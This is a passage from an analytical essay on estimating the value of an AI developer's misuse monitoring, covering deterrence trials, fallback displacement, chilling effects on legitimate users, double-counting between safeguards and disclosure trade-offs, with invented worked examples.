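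### Notices that spread and people who leave

If someone posts the notice on a forum, people in the unwarned group will read it too. If a third of that group learn about it and react as the warned users do, the expected number of cases in that group falls from 150 to 135. The measured effect then shrinks from 30% to 22%, and the developer needs about 31 million accounts in each group to detect it. The developer can ask a sample of users in both groups what they believe about monitoring. If their answers are the same, the trial hasn't changed p, and the developer can't use it to learn whether p matters.

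Offenders who switch accounts create an error in the opposite direction. Suppose each group has 150 offenders, and 20 in the warned group switch to new accounts that the developer fails to link to them. If those accounts are all assigned to the other group, the count becomes 130 against 170. The notice appears to have reduced misuse by 24%, although all 300 people carried on. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided this kind of error by comparing each group of cars with its own earlier trend, because displaced thefts had made the unprotected states an unsuitable comparison.

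The trial also can't show whether people who moved to another company's model did the same harm there. Victims' reports by region would include some of that harm, whichever model the offender used.

### Leaving some users without a notice

The researchers who used decoys could leave people unwarned without putting real victims at risk, but a trial on a live AI service can't avoid that risk. If the notice works as assumed, the group without it will produce about 45 more detected cases, plus others that the detector misses, and some of these additional cases will have victims.

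The case for running the trial anyway is that nobody yet knows whether the notice helps. It could do nothing or teach offenders to hide. It could also have a chilling effect on legitimate users, which the trial would measure far more precisely than deterrence. If 80% of users normally return the following month, a trial with 15 million users in each group could detect a drop of 0.04 percentage points, or about 6,000 people.

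If a developer shows no notice today, a trial leaves the comparison group no worse off, provided that the developer withholds only the notice and keeps its filters, bans and police referrals for everyone. The developer can also leave fewer accounts unwarned by making the warned group larger. With 85 million warned accounts, about 9.4 million unwarned accounts give the same statistical power as two groups of 15 million. The developer should commit in advance to ending the trial early if the benefit becomes clear, and then showing the notice to everyone.

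Users who ask about dangerous pathogens should all see the notice from the start. The trial could never measure the notice's effect on biological attacks, so withholding it would teach us nothing.

Consent is harder to resolve. Participants in the study of flattering chatbots agreed to take part, but if a developer asked users to join a trial of a monitoring notice, the request would also warn the group that isn't meant to see the notice. An independent ethics board could decide whether the developer may run the trial without asking users first and tell them afterwards.

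### From fraudsters to terrorists and states

If the trial finds that a notice reduces fraud by 30%, that figure may not apply to terrorists and state hackers, because they differ from fraudsters in what they stand to gain and lose. The person in the first section's example had an expected gain of 10, an alternative worth 4 and a loss of 40 if caught. A state hacker with the same gain and alternative, whom foreign police can't arrest, might lose only 5. Even if detection were certain, the hacker would have a net gain of 5, which is more than the 4 from the alternative, so no notice would deter them.

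Some evidence suggests that more capable offenders respond less to warnings. Testa and colleagues found in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* that a warning banner made intruders with limited privileges on the hacked computer less likely to enter commands, but had no such effect on those with full administrative control. Privileges are only a rough indicator of skill, and these intruders were not necessarily working for a state.

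Some terrorists, however, could be easier to deter than fraudsters. A hesitant novice planning a biological attack may face life in prison and may need hundreds of answers without once being caught, while a fraudster risks only losing an account. Someone who expects to die in the attack may not care about prison, but would still want to avoid being stopped beforehand. The result for fraud is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for terrorism.

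A developer can use the trial to compare the notice's effect on careless offenders with its effect on skilled ones, who use stolen payment cards or split their tasks. If the notice deters a smaller share of the skilled offenders, the developer has a reason to assume an even smaller effect on state hackers. But if the two kinds of offender are equally common, detecting a difference between them as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many accounts as detecting the overall effect, or 60 million in each trial group. Even with a clear pattern among fraudsters, the developer would have to use judgement to estimate the effect on the rarest attackers, and its range for state hackers should include zero.

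## Putting a value on deterred misuse

A deterred attempt is worth the harm it would have done, less the harm the same person goes on to do by other means. Most attempts would fail anyway, so both amounts are expected values, meaning a loss multiplied by its chance of happening. For one year,

deterrence value = N × d × H × (r − s × f)

N is the number of would-be attempts and d the deterred share, as before. The other terms are

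- H, the harm done by an attempt that succeeds
- r, the chance that an attempt with the developer's model succeeds if monitoring doesn't interrupt it
- s, the share of deterred people who carry on by another means, such as an open-weight model
- f, their chance of success with that fallback.

Suppose a successful cyberattack does $1 billion of damage and 1% of attempts succeed, so each attempt does $10 million of expected harm. If half of the deterred attackers switch to a fallback method that succeeds 0.5% of the time, the remaining expected harm averages $2.5 million per deterred attempt, so deterring one attempt is worth $7.5 million. This assumes that a successful attack does the same damage by either method. If a successful fallback attack does only $500 million of damage, the remaining harm falls to $1.25 million and the value rises to $8.75 million.

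The developer should calculate the value separately for each kind of misuse and add up the results, because using the average harm across all kinds can give a badly wrong total. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters would each do an expected $5,000 of harm, two serious attackers would each do $10 million, and monitoring deters half of the fraudsters and neither of the attackers. Ignoring fallbacks, deterrence is worth $2.5 million. The average harm per attempt is about $25,000, and multiplying that by the 500 deterred attempts gives $12.5 million, which is five times the correct value.

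The net value of the whole programme also includes attempts that monitoring interrupts, and its costs:

net value = deterrence value + value of interrupted attempts − K − L

K is the yearly cost of running the monitoring and L is the loss to legitimate users. The value of an interrupted attempt has the same form as that of a deterred one, because a banned user can also turn to a fallback. The share who do so may be higher than among deterred users, since banned users have already shown they are willing to try. Detecting a request that the model refused, or detecting misuse after the harm was done, adds no value here unless it prevents a later attempt.

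### Harm that moves to another target

Terrorism analysts studied the fallback problem before AI developers faced it. *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009), a RAND Corporation paper, sets out a framework for comparing the deterrent value of security systems. It discusses "risk transfer", in which deterring an attack on one target increases the danger to another, possibly one the defender values highly.

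Taquechel and Lewis (2012), in *How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk*, illustrate this numerically with an invented example of a chemical plant and a ferry terminal in the same port. They measure deterrence as the proportional fall in an attacker's intent, much as d is the proportional fall in attempts. An attacker can strike the plant, the terminal, both or neither. The attacker's intent to choose an option is that option's share of the total expected gain from all four.

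If the government strengthens security only at the plant, the intent to attack the plant alone falls from 12.6% to 3.5%, which Taquechel and Lewis count as 72% deterrence. The intent to attack only the terminal rises from 37.4% to 46.5%, or −24% deterrence. The expected loss across both targets falls by only 7%, from about $828,000 to $768,000. An agency that reported the 72% would be ignoring the attacks displaced to the terminal, just as a developer ignores displaced misuse if it counts only the attempts missing from its own system.

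The example has a limitation that matters more for AI. Doing nothing brings the attacker no gain, so that option's share of intent is always zero, and no amount of security can persuade the attacker to give up. This means s is fixed at 100%. That assumption may suit a determined terrorist group, but it would be too pessimistic for a bored teenager considering fraud.

### The break-even number

A developer that can't estimate N or d can still work out how many attempts monitoring would have to deter to pay for itself:

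break-even number = (K + L − value of interrupted attempts) / (H × (r − s × f))

Suppose monitoring costs $20 million a year, legitimate users lose another $10 million, and interrupted attempts are worth nothing. With H at $1 billion and r at 1%, the answer depends on the fallback:

| What deterred attackers do | Value of each deterred attempt | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| All give up | $10 million | 3 |
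| Half use a fallback with a 0.5% chance | $7.5 million | 4 |
| All use a fallback with a 0.9% chance | $1 million | 30 |
| All use a fallback with a 1% chance | $0 | None is enough |
| All use a fallback with a 1.2% chance | −$2 million | Deterrence adds harm |

If the fallback's chance of success rises from 0.9% to 1%, the target goes from demanding to impossible. The developer can't make it achievable by spending less on monitoring, although the monitoring might still be worth having for the attempts it interrupts.

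A break-even number is the amount of deterrence a programme would need to cover its costs. If monitoring has to deter four attackers a year, how demanding that is depends on how many people would otherwise try. If 1,000 would, d has to be only 0.4%. If 10 would, d has to be 40%, and if only three would, the programme can't break even. The break-even calculation provides no evidence about which of these is right. Similarly, $900 million a year is what the deterrent effect of air marshals would have to be worth for them to break even, not an estimate of what it is worth.

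Break-even analysis is most useful when the answer is extreme. If interrupted attempts are already worth $30 million, the programme needs no deterrence to break even. If it would have to deter 500 people a year from a crime that perhaps 50 would attempt, the developer can reject deterrence as a justification without estimating d.

### What legitimate users lose

The $10 million estimate for user losses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a monitor's false positives amount to 0.1% of 100 million users in a year, it wrongly flags 100,000 people. If it also flags 900 of 1,000 offenders, fewer than one flagged user in 100 is an offender.

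The loss to each of the 100,000 depends on what the developer does next. Suppose staff review every flag:

| What happens to the legitimate user | People | Assumed loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the conversation and clears the user | 98,000 | $5 | $0.5 million |
| The developer closes the account | 1,980 | $1,000 | $2 million |
| The developer closes the account and reports the user to the police | 20 | $100,000 | $2 million |

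The total is about $4.5 million. If software closed all 100,000 accounts without a review, the loss would be $100 million. At ten minutes per case and $60 an hour, the reviews cost about $1 million, so they are clearly worthwhile. They prevent most of the wrongful bans, but staff have to read the private conversations of all 100,000 innocent people, which is a smaller harm than banning them.

All 100 million users lose some privacy, including those whom the monitor never flags. If that loss is valued at three cents per user, it totals $3 million; at a dollar per user, it totals $100 million, and the break-even number in the main example rises from 4 to 17. A developer could ask users how much they would pay for an unmonitored service, or how large a discount would persuade them to accept a monitored one. The two answers may differ a lot, and neither gives a precise price for privacy.

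The third loss is the chilling effect. Suppose 2% of users have legitimate questions on sensitive subjects such as extremism or poisons, and 5% of them, or 100,000 people, stop asking. If each loses $25 of value, this loss is $2.5 million, which brings the three losses to $10 million.

Some people will object to putting any price on a wrongful police visit, especially if the person who suffers it gains nothing from the programme. An average also hides who is harmed. False positives fall mostly on virologists, security researchers and crime novelists, and a blocked vaccine project can harm people who have never used the model. A developer can respond by setting limits before calculating anything, such as no referral to the police without two human reviewers, and then valuing only the programmes that meet them. It should still publish the number of people affected next to the dollar figure,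 so that readers who reject the prices can judge the numbers for themselves.

### Evidence on chilling effects

The 5% above comes from a study of Google searches before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US government was collecting data from large internet companies. According to an abstract published by The Living Library, Marthews and Tucker studied 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was. People became less likely to search for terms that they thought might get them into trouble with the US government, and searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%.

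Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), lists several weaknesses of that study. Google publishes only adjusted figures, so it is hard to tell how many searches people gave up. There was no true control group, because the news reached everyone. People may also have run the same searches on another search engine, in which case they lost little. Legitimate users of a monitored AI system could likewise switch to another system, which would be a form of displacement.

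Penney tried to improve on the design with data from Wikipedia, which publishes raw page views. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a US government watch list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together they received 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid the topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

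Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the revelations. To separate a sudden change from a gradual trend, Penney fitted one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. The gap between the lines was 995,085 views, more than 30% of the total for May 2013.

The article on Hamas had a large influence on the results. Its views rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, to more than a million in the latter month, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the sudden drop was just under 25%, and the trend turned from growth of about 41,000 views a month to a decline of about 26,000. The trend did not change significantly when the article was included. The evidence for an immediate fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for a lasting one.

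Total views of English Wikipedia also fell by 15% in June 2013. Penney subtracts this and attributes the remaining 10 percentage points to something other than the general drop in traffic. His data include only one earlier June, so they are weak evidence of how much views normally fall at the start of summer.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises the care Penney took but points out that he counted only desktop views of the 48 articles, while his figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms. Readers were moving to phones at the time, which would have lowered his counts for the articles but not the total. This could explain part of the gradual decline, but it does not easily explain a sharp drop within a month.

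The findings became evidence in a lawsuit by Wikipedia's parent foundation against the National Security Agency. Salzberg, the US government's expert, argued in the *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019) that Penney's comparison groups were unsuitable, that data ending in July 2014 could not show an effect years later, and that nothing tied a fall in views to the surveillance programme in dispute. Penney had already rejected Salzberg's analysis as flawed in the *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019).

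Other studies found weaker evidence of a chilling effect. Penney cites a study by Preibusch, based on Bing searches and data on a privacy-protecting browser, which found that people changed their behaviour only briefly after the leaks. An experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online chilled behaviour, though its participants were partly self-selected.

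News of surveillance probably deters some people from lawful reading, but the size and duration of the effect are uncertain. If 25% of the people with sensitive questions stopped asking them, instead of 5%, the loss in the example would be $12.5 million instead of $2.5 million, and the break-even number would rise from 4 to 6. The effect could be larger for users of AI systems than for Wikipedia readers, because people reveal more to a chatbot than they do by reading an encyclopedia, or smaller, because a company is doing the monitoring rather than a government.

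A developer can replace these borrowed percentages with measurements from its own users, as in the trial of a monitoring notice. The developer should check what people ask as well as whether they return, because a count of active accounts would not show that someone had stopped asking a chatbot about an overdose if they still used it for recipes.

### The value of the next dollar

A programme can be well worth its total cost even if its last few million dollars are wasted. Suppose each deterred attempt is worth $7.5 million and, leaving user losses aside, spending has these effects:

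| Yearly spending | Attempts deterred | Benefit | Benefit per dollar | Benefit of the last $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6 | $45 million | $4.50 | $45 million |
| $20 million | 9 | $67.5 million | $3.38 | $22.5 million |
| $30 million | 10 | $75 million | $2.50 | $7.5 million |

At $30 million, the programme still returns $2.50 per dollar on average, but the last $10 million produced only $7.5 million of benefit. The last column is therefore the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to increase its budget. User losses usually weaken the case for extra spending further, because a monitor set to catch more offenders also flags more innocent people.

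Taquechel and Lewis's port example illustrates the difference. The grant for the plant costs $1 million and the grant for the ferry terminal costs $2 million. Using the paper's risk figures, the terminal's grant reduces expected losses by about 25 cents per dollar spent, and the two grants together reduce them by 21 cents. Once the terminal has its grant, the extra $1 million for the plant saves only 13 cents per dollar. The paper ranks the combined grant first for return on investment, but by these figures the terminal's grant alone has a higher return.

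Returns on monitoring spending don't always fall from the start. The first few million dollars may deter nobody, because people change their minds only when their estimate of the risk passes a threshold. Poor results from a small programme could therefore be a reason to stop or to spend more, and the developer can't tell which without evidence of how risky offenders believe misuse to be.

Returns can also fall over time even if spending stays the same. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts Deployed Against a Dynamic Terrorist Threat*, warns that violent groups respond to effective defences by changing their behaviour to regain what they have lost. A value calculated before offenders adapted may be too high a year later.

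### Very large, very unlikely harms

Righetti's bioterrorism estimates, discussed earlier, imply about one success for every 1,700 attempts to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. If an epidemic did $1 trillion of damage and the deterred attacker had no fallback, each deterred attempt would be worth about $580 million. A programme that cost $30 million a year would pay for itself by deterring one such attempt every 19 years.

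Supporters of monitoring can fairly argue that leaving out such harms would be absurd, since they may make up most of the expected damage from misuse. But nobody could observe the difference between a programme that deters one attempt in 19 years and one that deters none. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is also very wide. With his central estimate of the number of attempts, a single deterred attempt could be worth anything from $77 million to $5.4 billion, which makes almost any monitoring budget look worthwhile.

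Large harms also magnify the effect of mistakes about the fallback. If r is 0.06% and every deterred person instead uses an open-weight model with a 0.07% chance of success, each deterred attempt increases expected harm by $100 million. No test could reliably distinguish 0.06% from 0.07%, so the developer may not know whether deterrence in this category reduces or increases expected harm.

An analysis that counts a small chance of preventing a catastrophe in favour of monitoring must also count a small chance of causing one against it. For example, if wrongly blocking biologists has a one-in-10,000 chance of delaying a vaccine, and the delay would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $100 million. The same reasoning applies to other precautions. If better refusals would reduce the chance of an epidemic more than monitoring would for the same $30 million, the huge harm an epidemic would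 do is a reason to spend the money on refusals instead.

A developer should also report catastrophic harms, such as epidemics, on a separate line. If the value of deterring fraud and ordinary hacking alone exceeds the programme's cost, the case for funding it doesn't depend on the disputed estimate for epidemics. If the programme is worth its cost only when epidemics are included, the people who approve the budget should know that they are relying on a judgement that no foreseeable evidence will confirm.

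### Sharing the credit

Monitoring both deters attempts and interrupts them, and an analyst who values each effect separately can count the same harm twice. John, Dillon and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence*, demonstrate this with an invented example of explosives-detecting dogs at an airport. The dogs cut the yearly chance of a bomb attack from 5% to 1% and of a gun attack from 5% to 4%. They also raise the chance of stopping an attacker from 70% to 90% for bombs and from 70% to 80% for guns.

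| What the dogs change | Reduction in expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Attackers' choices and the chance of stopping them | $35.7 million |
| Attackers' choices only | $28.2 million |
| The chance of stopping them only | $25.5 million |

The two separate effects add up to $53.7 million, $18 million more than the dogs are worth, because the sum double-counts attacks that the dogs would have deterred but would also have stopped. If the airport already had the better detection, deterrence would add only $10.2 million. John and colleagues describe a method that gives this lower figure, but their worked example reports $28.2 million as the value of deterrence. A later journal paper, *Partitioning the Expected Value of Countermeasures with an Application to Terrorism*, applies the same approach to defences against missile attacks on airliners.

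The formula at the start of this section avoids counting the overlap twice if the developer is consistent. Suppose there are 10 would-be attempts. Monitoring deters half of them and interrupts half of the remaining attempts, after which those users give up. Deterring 5 attempts is worth $7.5 million each, or $37.5 million, and interrupting half of the other 5 is worth $25 million, for a total of $62.5 million. If the developer instead credits interruption first, it is worth half the harm of all 10 attempts, or $50 million. Each deterred attempt then adds only $2.5 million, because interruption has already cut its chance of success to 0.5%, so the total is still $62.5 million. Adding the $37.5 million to the $50 million would count some of the prevented harm twice.

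The same problem arises between different safeguards. Imagine 100 people who would misuse a model without safeguards. Refusals or monitoring alone would deter 60 of them, and the two together would deter 80. If the team behind each safeguard claims 60, their claims add up to 120, which is more than the 100 people in the example.

The right figure depends on the decision. If the company is deciding whether to end monitoring but keep refusals, the figure is the 20 people whom monitoring deters when refusals are already in place. The formula already gives this figure, because N counts only the attempts people would make with everything except monitoring in place. Here N is 40 and d is 50%. If the company is deciding whether to end both safeguards, the figure is the 80 people they deter together. To divide that total between the safeguards, the company can average each one's effect over the two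 orders in which it could have introduced them. Monitoring deters 60 people if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 40, and the share for refusals is also 40. These shares, known as Shapley values, always add up to the total, but they don't measure how much deterrence the company would lose by ending either safeguard.

Counting each safeguard last, by what it adds to all the others, can also exaggerate deterrence. Suppose bans alone deter nobody because users simply return, and identity checks alone deter nobody because no one is looking for misuse, but together they deter 50 people. Without either one, none of the 50 would be deterred, so each team could truthfully call its work essential, and together the teams would claim to have deterred 100 people.

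Outside controls, such as police investigations or checks by suppliers of dangerous materials, raise the same question. They also change over time. If the police become better at catching fraudsters, fewer people will attempt fraud, and the value of monitoring can fall even if the monitoring works as well as before.

### How much to tell the public

Monitoring that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, but a detailed description helps offenders to evade it. Suppose there are 100 would-be attempts, r is 1%, and half of the people deterred use a fallback with a 0.5% chance. The developer could say nothing, announce in general terms that it monitors for misuse and reports serious cases, or publish exactly what its software looks for:

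| | Attempts made | Share interrupted | Expected successes, including fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
| General announcement | 70 | 50% | 0.43 |
| Full technical details | 60 | 20% | 0.58 |

In this example, the details deter another 10 people but help the other 60 so much that the outcome is worse than silence. The general announcement does best. But if the fallback were stronger, so that everyone deterred had a 0.9% chance of success elsewhere, the announcement would lead to 0.62 expected successes. Silence would then be better, because attackers would stay on a system that stops half of them.

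Taquechel and Lewis found a similar pattern in their port when they compared attackers who know about the new security with attackers who have to guess. Some guessers assume that the government has done nothing, some that it has halved the target's weaknesses and the possible damage, and some that it has cut both by 95%. When the government protects the less valuable chemical plant, it does better to hide the improvement from attackers who assume nothing has changed, and to reveal it to those who assume a 95% cut. In both cases, the plant looks more attractive than it otherwise would, which draws attackers away from the more valuable terminal.

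Taquechel and Lewis caution that these results may not hold with other figures, and they assume that attackers believe what the defender announces. The lesson for an AI developer is to compare the monitored system with the attacker's fallback before publicising anything. Publicity is most useful where the fallback is much worse for the attacker, as it may be for a new capability that no open-weight model has yet.

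If monitoring is secret, users can't object to it, and outsiders can't check whether it works or whom it wrongly flags. A developer can address much of this problem by publishing the kinds of misuse it looks for, the consequences, the number of bans and the right to appeal. It can still show its thresholds and warning signs only to independent auditors. Even a general announcement can discourage legitimate use, so the developer should subtract any additional loss of such use from the benefit of publicity.

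### Reporting the result

A single figure for the value of deterrence leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. Taquechel and Lewis recommend reporting how far a measure deters attackers, how much expected loss remains and what the measure costs. A developer can also give a range for each term and label its source as "measured" if it comes from data on the developer's own system or tests, "borrowed" if it comes from another field or company, or "judged" if it is someone's informed opinion.

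Here is what a report on one category, serious cyberattacks, might look like. All the figures are invented.

| Term | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attempts a year (N) | 10 | 30 | 100 | Judged by outside experts |
| Deterred share (d) | 0% | 15% | 30% | Borrowed from experiments with warnings |
| Harm of a success (H) | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Borrowed from losses in past attacks |
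| Chance of success (r) | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | Judged, with help from red-team tests |
| Share who use a fallback (s) | 100% | 50% | 25% | Judged |
| Fallback's chance of success (f), as a share of r | 90% | 50% | 20% | Measured on test tasks with an open-weight model |
| Value of interrupted attempts | $0 | $5 million | $20 million | Cases measured, harm judged |
| Running cost (K) | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | Measured |
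| User losses (L) | $30 million | $10 million | $5 million | False positives measured, the rest judged |
| **Net value** | **−$50 million** | **$9 million** | **$850 million** | Judged |

The table marks the net value "judged" because it is a product of other terms and is no better supported than the weakest of them. The table gives f as a share of r because a task that is hard with one model is usually hard with another. Giving f and r separate ranges would allow implausible combinations, such as an attack that is nearly impossible with the best model but easy with a weaker one.

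The range from −$50 million to $850 million is too wide to guide a decision, partly because its endpoints come from setting every term to its worst or best value at once. The developer can draw thousands of random combinations from the terms' ranges, as Musser did for propaganda costs, and report how often the net value is above zero. That percentage would still depend on the terms estimated by judgment, so the report should also show how it changes when N or d is halved.

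With the central values, monitoring breaks even if it deters about 3.3 attempts a year, or 11% of the 30 would-be attempts. The central estimate of d is 15%, with a range of 0% to 30%. The programme may well pay for itself, but this depends on a borrowed percentage, and a better estimate of d would be worth more to the developer than a more exact figure for running costs.

The report should state which other safeguards were in place, whether the figures describe the whole programme or a proposed change to it, and when each estimate was made. The fallback terms will probably go out of date first. A developer that measured f against last year's open-weight models should repeat the test whenever a stronger one is released, because the same monitoring may then prevent much less harm.
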